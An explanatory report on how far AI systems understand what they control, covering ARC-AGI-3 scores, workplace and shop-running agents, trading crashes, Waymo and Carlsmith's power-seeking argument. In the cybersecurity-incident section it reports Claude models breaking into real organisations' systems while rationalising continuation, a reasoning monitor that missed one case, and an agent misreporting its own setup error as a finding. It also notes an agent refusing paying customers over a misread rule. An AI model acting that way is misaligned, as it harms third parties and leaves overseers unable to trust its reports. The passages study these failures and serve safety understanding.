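Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, used the same kind of coloured-grid puzzles as ConceptARC. Every puzzle had its own rule, so memorised answers didn't help. The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder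 successor.

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from a shortcut. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times, until hardly any puzzle is really new to it. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the code. The model had almost certainly been trained on puzzles in this format. The test was therefore less unfamiliar than its designers intended, though this doesn't mean the model had seen the test puzzles themselves, which are private.

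### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, mouse clicks. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the player can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects can move, collide or sit inside one another.

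A player might press a key, see a block slide, and guess that the block has to fill a gap of the same shape. On the next level, the gap might open only after the block touches something else. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, so a player who passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

The scoring follows Chollet's definition. At launch, the score for each completed level was

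score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, an AI that also needs 10 gets full marks, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. In practice, official runs stop an agent when it has used five times as many actions as the median person, so the 100-action attempt would usually earn nothing. The agent also couldn't go on to the later levels, which count for more.

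This penalizes trial and error. An agent that discovers the rules by pressing every key in every position may finish a level, but it will receive very little credit. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and set a limit of one success in 10,000 tries. The introductory levels are easier, and random play can sometimes solve them.

However, the score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move, or work through hundreds of possible sequences in its notes, without losing points. The game also waits for each move, so speed doesn't affect the score. A model can therefore still use brute-force search, but it has to search in its own reasoning, which requires working out how the game behaves. If it has the rules wrong, searching faster will still produce a plan that fails.

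That makes ARC-AGI-3 a fairly good test of whether a system can build a world model from little experience, but a poor measure of efficiency in any wider sense. In September, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while people can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this only means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human baseline is also better than average. At launch, it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Someone who finished every level but took 40% more actions than the baseline would score only 51%.

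### From below 1% to 100%

All four leading models that the foundation tested in March scored below 1%. By the end of the year, the best score was 100%:

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading models (March) | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
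| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | – |

Even the early increases were large. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly 20 times as much as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. Sol still failed at most of the games, though ordinary people find them fairly easy. Opus 5 then scored almost four times as much as Sol. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the newest results, which the foundation released on 4 December.

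The two columns are part of a dispute about what the test should measure. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, so OpenAI's models lost the rest of their reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran Sol with two settings from its API. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

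Chollet replied that harnesses are off limits if they were built for the benchmark or given knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores.

OpenAI executives presented GPT-6 Astra as the possible start of an era of artificial general intelligence, but critics objected that its 99.9% score depended on the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that when Astra's reasoning was kept between moves, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. She adds that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses.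 Fairer comparisons, with both models in the same harness, are 62.7% with 7.8%, or 99.9% with 38.3%.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores is real, but it is mostly evidence about memory. A chess player who forgot after every move why she made it, and had only a few notes to go on, would play worse than usual, but that wouldn't show that she understood chess less well. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can work out about a new game.

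The harness contained no hints about the games, and keeping the reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra across nearly all of them. Before launch, the foundation had tested the effect of including hints by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. The hand-made strategy in a harness from Duke University helped only where it fit. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

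Some of the published figures have changed. In April, the foundation adopted a more typical strong player as the baseline and added a small bonus for beating it, so playing one level very efficiently can now make up for playing another in the same game slightly inefficiently. A score near 100% therefore doesn't require matching the baseline on every level. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* lists Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, up from 0.25% in March, and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%, down from 0.26%. Constantin reports that after GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI revised five of the metrics it had published for the model. These changes don't alter the main result that scores rose from near 0% to near 100% in about six months.

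### How Astra played

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On average, it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Random guessing can't explain these results, and neither can memorised moves, because the games were private.

ARC Prize also found that Astra reasoned by turning each game into a short set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. This looks like the kind of compression that Queloz and Beckmann associate with understanding, because a few rules summarized a long record of what had happened on the screen and predicted what would happen next. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

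Although a model may not follow the rules it writes down, its notes in the standard harness are its main link to what it learned on earlier moves, so the rules in them very likely affect how it plays. A wrong rule would also lead it to take extra actions. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to meet both the ability-based and the model-based standards for human-level understanding in these games.

The games may have been less unfamiliar to the later models than they seem. Anthropic and OpenAI developed these models after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained them on large numbers of similar games without seeing the private ones. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, from The Decoder, reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, no better than Fable 5 or the Chinese model Kimi K3, although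 it had clearly beaten Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by playing. On another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

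People benefit from familiar genres too, and someone who has played computer games since childhood brings that experience to a new one. Prior experience is a problem for the test only if the skill doesn't transfer to other genres. Witness is one person's benchmark, and its results concern Opus 5, which GPT-6 Astra later overtook by a wide margin. These results are a reason for caution about what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but weak evidence about the models that led the table in December.

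The foundation itself doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Its games are closed worlds where the same action in the same state always has the same effect, which is rarely true elsewhere. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

### Two thirds of an employee's standard

Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis, coding and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each model had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against criteria that it would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

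Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are about two thirds of the way to replacing the staff. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

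In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, even though it had all the information it needed to see that its own setting had caused them. Understanding an experiment means grasping how the result depends on the set-up, and Astra missed that connection only weeks after it had worked out the hidden rules of dozens of games.

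Fable 5.1 typically made a different kind of mistake. Epoch asked it for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. It produced a chart crowded with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Judging what a reader needs is also part of the job, and the model may have failed at that more than at understanding the data.

Epoch's standard is demanding in ways that have little to do with understanding. Its employees know their colleagues' preferences, and a competent researcher from elsewhere might also miss some of the criteria on the first day. A better test would compare AI with such a newcomer, given the same files and tasks. The average also excludes making basic charts, a task Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. In an earlier test, when the Epoch researcher Anson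 Ho tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

The models did best on clearly defined work and worst where they had to use judgement, much as they do better when a verifier can check their answers. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra. He calls it very intelligent but very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. His evidence is a collection of users' impressions, and some of those users liked the model, particularly for mathematics.

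A model that scored 100% on games where the player has to discover the goal can still be bad at finding goals that people leave unstated. In a game, the level ends when the player guesses right, and the player can try something else after a wrong guess. A person who asks for a report may not know exactly what they want until they see the wrong thing, and by then the work is finished.

### When the simulation was real

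Sometimes the description of a task is wrong, and a competent person is expected to notice. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models failed to notice, or noticed and carried on. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to get into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, which described a fictional setting, they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake gave them access, and they got into real organisations' systems.

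In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. The company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now identifies the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

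The three incidents that Anthropic has studied closely differ in what the model grasped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which shows that it could use a correction to the one important fact it had misunderstood.

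An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. Most of the evidence it found suggested that the internet was real, but the model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. A configuration mistake was far more likely, and a competent person would have thought of that. The model eventually realised its error and stopped at once. That may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

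The most worrying case is Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation while it released harmful software that real computers installed and while it then got into a real company's database. Anthropic ran several experiments to find out whether the model had failed to recognise the evidence that these systems were real. In one, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen, without the rest of the history, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

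So Mythos 5 was able to recognise the signs. This experiment alone doesn't prove that it recognised them at the time, because the copies lacked the history that had suggested the opposite conclusion. Someone told that a fire alarm is a drill may reasonably ignore a faint smell of smoke that would worry a new arrival.

In the next experiment, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt. During the incident, it had also responded to signs that the surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work either way. These findings make it harder to blame its actions on a mistaken belief that the surroundings weren't real.

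Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers when researchers questioned it afterwards, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Anthropic found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Together, the evidence favours the view that Mythos 5 partly understood the situation but discounted that understanding.

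Whether that was a failure of understanding depends on why the evidence had so little effect. If Mythos 5 represented the danger but gave more weight to finishing the task, it understood its situation and had bad priorities. If its drive to finish distorted its picture of the situation, its understanding was poor as well, because a world model has to guide behaviour to be useful. People who talk themselves into a risky investment often do some of both, and Anthropic's experiments can't fully separate the two explanations for Mythos 5.

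In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right. This doesn't show that they can tell a simulation from the real world, because a model that calls everything a simulation would behave the same way. Anthropic says these were tests of hacking, run without the safeguards on its public products, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

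Anthropic also tested its automatic monitors on the records of the incidents. Some of the monitors would have blocked the attacks. A new type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event for signs of reckless behaviour, caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

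## Can something control large resources without understanding them?

Claude Mythos 5 got into a company's database that nobody had meant to open to it. Most machines, though, gain control because an owner puts them in charge. The owner may also supply much of the understanding by writing the rules, watching for mistakes or arranging the surroundings to make the job easy.

A system can control resources in four ways. It can carry out fixed rules, as a bank's computer does when it pays a standing order. It can use discretion that someone has granted it, as Mona does when it picks a supplier. It can acquire more through skill, for example by running a business at a profit. And it can keep what it has when others try to take it, which is harder because opponents look for weaknesses.

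A system that follows fixed rules can control large resources without understanding them. The US central bank's payment system moves trillions of dollars a day, and nobody thinks it understands money. But it hardly decides anything, since people wrote the rules and the banks choose the payments. The amount a system handles is therefore a poor measure of how much understanding its job requires. Using resources at its own discretion or acquiring more of them is more demanding, because the system has to choose in cases that nobody foresaw.

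### Competence without comprehension

A termite mound can stand several metres high, with air shafts, nurseries and gardens where the termites grow fungus. No termite has a plan for it. Each responds to what it meets nearby, such as damp soil or another termite's scent, and millions of these responses produce the mound. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compared such a mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks very much like it. Gaudí had drawings and could give reasons for them, whereas the termites have what Dennett called "competence without comprehension".

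Natural selection, which produced the termites, involves no comprehension. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the traits that helped. An 1868 critic of Darwin complained that, under this theory, a perfect machine could be made without anyone knowing how. Dennett thought this was an accurate description of a true theory.

Natural selection resembles brute-force search with survival as the verifier. It has had more than three billion years and has been extremely wasteful, since nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct. A shop manager with one budget can't rely on having that much time or surviving that many failures.

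The competence that selection produces also depends on familiar conditions. Army ants are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants in front. This usually works, but if a group loses the main column, its members may follow one another in a circle until most of them die.

### What a company knows

Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone, or even explain every part of one. Such a company is a familiar example of something that controls more than any one of its members understands.

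A company's decisions can even differ from what most of its directors think. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss how this happens in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree to open a warehouse only if demand is growing and the rent is affordable:

| | Is demand growing? | Is the rent affordable? | Open the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
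| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a board of three directors votes on each reason for opening a warehouse and follows the results, it can open a warehouse that two of the directors oppose. List and Pettit argue that groups which keep their decisions consistent in this way can be agents in their own right.

Controlling warehouses doesn't show that a company understands them. On an ability-based account of understanding, a good aircraft manufacturer understands airliners because it can redesign one to take a new engine. On a model-based account, the answer depends on whether the knowledge scattered across the company's drawings, records and employees fits together and guides what it does. On both accounts, the company relies on people who understand their own part of the work and can ask colleagues about other parts. Companies are therefore weak evidence that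 something could control large resources when nobody in it understands anything.

### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that acting successfully and being intelligent used to go together, but engineers have learned to build systems that act successfully without any intelligence. In his view, an agent has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without being directly prompted, and adapt, but it doesn't need thoughts or understanding.

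Luciano Floridi argues that machines can succeed without understanding partly because people rebuild the world around them, which he calls enveloping. A dishwasher can't recognise a plate or hold a sponge, but it cleans well because engineers built it as a sealed box with racks, where it only has to spray hot water in all directions. Barcodes similarly let a warehouse robot find a parcel without knowing what a parcel is.

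Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also describe agents without referring to human-like minds. They characterize agents by their autonomy, their effect on the world, the complexity of their goals and the range of their tasks. They write that a robot may cross a room and do complicated things there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

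But the robot probably does need some internal record of where the walls are. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for agency: a system must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adjust when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails the last two. If an electrician wired it backwards, so that it turned on the heating whenever the room was too warm, it would keep heating the room indefinitely. A driverless car meets the second condition, because it models how steering and braking will change its position.

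Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind gave this objection a mathematical form in 2024. They proved that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The better it performs, the more accurate the model has to be.

On a model-based account, a causal model that guides behaviour is a large part of understanding, though Floridi could reply that such a model isn't intelligence in his sense. His claim is much stronger inside an envelope, where little changes and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't rule out a system that performs only moderately well, or one that relies on people whenever something unusual happens.

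### Nine per cent of the last minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and quickly recovered, as Compliance Week reported. The two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to a program with one simple rule.

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which rise and fall with an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a computer program sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold.

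According to CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders were among its first buyers. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they try not to hold anything for long. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

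At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. By then, individual shares were also in trouble. Many automated traders had shut down when prices moved too far, leaving hardly any buyers, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* also describes how this withdrawal led to absurd prices.

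The program took high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is usually true, but this time much of the volume came from the same contracts being traded back and forth. Someone watching the price would have had good reason to slow down. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using some manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. In 2010 the program finished in about 20 minutes.

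The program wasn't the only cause. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and American prosecutors later accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel. But the regulators' account explains why the selling sped up when it should have slowed down. The exchange's safeguard stopped the fall, and the understanding behind it came from the people who had designed it beforehand.

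### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, had no such safeguard two years later. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight no longer used. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function.

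When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server therefore set off the old function. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The SEC found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It also found that Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

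People at Knight had a chance to prevent this. The system sent staff automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, Investment Executive reported. Nobody connected the emails to the orders that were about to go out. Engineers then made things worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to run on those too. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but it couldn't stop orders automatically when the firm exceeded its own limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

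The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this kind of problem half a century earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines may act so quickly that human criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was answering the view, held by many people, that machines could never escape human control because people could always study and correct what they did. A driver who sees a wall too late understands the danger but can't stop in time. Wiener concluded that before starting such a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

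Knight's machine had the right goal, to fill customers' orders, but it failed because it had stopped tracking how many shares it had already bought and sold. Wiener's warning therefore applies to a machine's information about its situation as well as to its goals. The five-second trading pause in 2010 shows one way to respond, by building safeguards that act as fast as the machine. But engineers can build automatic safeguards only against dangers they can describe in advance.

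Both trading programs controlled more money than nearly anyone does, and acted much faster, with almost no understanding. Their control was brief, and rules that people had written determined most of their decisions. Within days, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors, and a rival took it over the following year.

### A fridge with a manager

AI agents that run shops have real discretion. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and, for a time, told customers to send money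 to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced a plan to end discounts, then brought them back within days.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how newer models ran the shop and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost. These changes put some of a shopkeeper's understanding into the harness. A checklist can stop an agent from selling below cost even if the agent doesn't understand well why that matters.

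A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Miehling and colleagues argue that a group of agents can have abilities that none of its members has. Human companies show that this is possible, but they get much of the benefit from hiring people who know different things.

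Some of the remaining mistakes were forgivable. Both agents were willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either. The shopkeeper agent is harder to excuse for announcing, on one employee's word, that another had been elected chief executive.

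According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the seven vending machines it ran in company offices that year sold more than $14,000 of goods but made no meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent held a happy hour at which everything cost $1, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. Since it could do this calculation when asked, its mistake looks more like a failure to check than a lack of understanding, but a business can't rely on its customers to prompt such checks.

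### Luna and Mona

Agents in 2026 run larger businesses. Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. After five months it had a little over $60,000 left and about $20,000 in revenue, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The fees for the AI model alone were about as much as the shop's revenue.

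Luna's mistakes resemble Mona's. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. When two doctors visited to buy mugs, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The mugs arrived in pieces after about two weeks of emails and broken payment links.

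Andon Labs says that its shops have no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026), but people still make many of the judgements. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company eventually told Luna to look up its own policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times over employment law. It employs the workers directly and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone.

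One of the company's founders told Good Morning America that Luna can do each task on its own, such as buying stock and setting sensible prices, but may lack something "more strategic". This suggests that Luna knows the parts of shopkeeping without understanding how they depend on one another. Its prices aren't always sensible either. It was asking $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

Mona made this kind of mistake with pastries. In the summer, it stopped ordering any fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). In November, the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and a barista said lunchtime customers were walking out.

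Some waste is normally a sign of good ordering. Suppose a pastry costs 15 kronor and sells for 45. An extra one earns 30 kronor if someone buys it and loses 15 if nobody does, so it is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it is above

15 / (15 + 30) = 1/3.

A café that follows this rule will often have pastries left at closing time. The calculation leaves out the coffee that people buy with a pastry, which strengthens the case for ordering more. Mona eliminated the waste by giving up the sales. GPT-5.5 could almost certainly have done this calculation if asked, but nobody had told it that it was relevant.

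The café's baristas supply some of the understanding that Mona lacks. Willison notes that they put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, which they call the Hall of Shame. But they can't overrule Mona on what to order, so they had nothing to sell even though they knew the display was empty.

### Twelve sales

An agent that could make a steady profit would no longer depend on an owner's generosity and could expand. Andon Labs tests this with Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this figure is not the result of a person running the business under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that even the top models made only a small fraction of that amount.

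In late 2026 the company tried the same thing with real money. It gave three of the strongest models $1,000 for each of five businesses, which the models had to invent. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The models could start other agents to help them but couldn't contact strangers to sell things. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

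| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Fable's same-day funeral programmes brought in $338, more than any other product, but also made the biggest loss, $503.

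Advertising explains much of Fable's loss. About 1.7% of people who clicked its adverts bought something, while businesses run by people typically sell to about 4%. Fable's average sale was $63, so it could pay at most about $1.08 per click without losing money, even before other costs. At 4%, it could have paid about $2.54.

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on adverts, filed 21 requests for human help, and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Andon Labs thinks it had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. If so, Astra understood the contest quite well, because 77 hours is very little time for a new business to earn back its costs. Most people would probably have lost money too, but the test had no human comparison group. The test shows that these models can't yet make a profit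 on $1,000 within three days, but it is weak evidence of what they could do in a year.

A system may also be able to make money without understanding customers. Petersson of Andon Labs says that more ruthless models made larger profits in the company's tests, according to etailment. Trading programs earn a lot at high speed while representing hardly anything about the companies whose shares they trade. But people design those programs, watch them and replace them when the market changes. No known AI system has built up a large fortune without that kind of help, so the evidence that AI can acquire large resources is much weaker than the evidence that it can control resources an owner gives it.

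### Cones on the freeway

Waymo's cars are the best case for granting a machine discretion. They make life-and-death decisions in traffic on more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison, but small errors in its method couldn't explain a gap that large.

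A system with no model of traffic couldn't achieve this. City streets are full of new combinations of cyclists, parked vans and pedestrians, and a car has to predict what each will do next. If we judge understanding by ability, Waymo's cars understand ordinary driving at least as well as people do. But quick reactions and constant attention also help, so the crash figures don't show how much of the success comes from understanding.

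The cars also depend on prepared surroundings and human help. Waymo maps its service areas in detail beforehand, and lanes, signs and traffic lights make everyone's behaviour more predictable. When a car is unsure, it can ask remote staff for advice. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars relied on that advice. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed thousands of such junctions. But some asked staff to confirm first, and so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed and stationary cars blocked traffic.

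Construction zones also disrupt the envelope, because workers move the lanes. In one of the November incidents that led California to bar the cars from its freeways, a car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A competent driver who had never seen a closure like that would still assume the police had a reason for blocking the road. Human drivers make bad mistakes near roadworks too, so a fair comparison would need the rate at which they enter closures. The ban still allowed the cars on city streets, where their maps and safety record are better evidence of what they can handle.

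## Could such a system take and keep power against resistance?

Waymo's cars had no way to resist when California barred them from its freeways, and Andon Labs could remove Mona just as easily. Both systems have power only as long as people allow it. Taking power that people didn't mean to give, or keeping power they wanted back, would be harder. Could a system do that if it were faster than people but understood less?

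### Opponents who adapt

A flood can destroy a town without understanding it, but keeping power against people is harder because they change their plans in response. They go to court, cut off money, find allies and rewrite the rules. A system that holds out against them for long has to cope with moves that nobody has made before. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones shows how badly a highly skilled system can do when an opponent chooses the situations.

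The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this kind of understanding a condition of the danger. His argument concerns the years up to 2070 and has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. People will be able to build and afford AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
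3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

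In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Advanced capability means beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans using models of the world. A planner has strategic awareness if those models are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and it would use the same models in its plans. Carlsmith thinks that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board, and that driverless cars probably lack it too.

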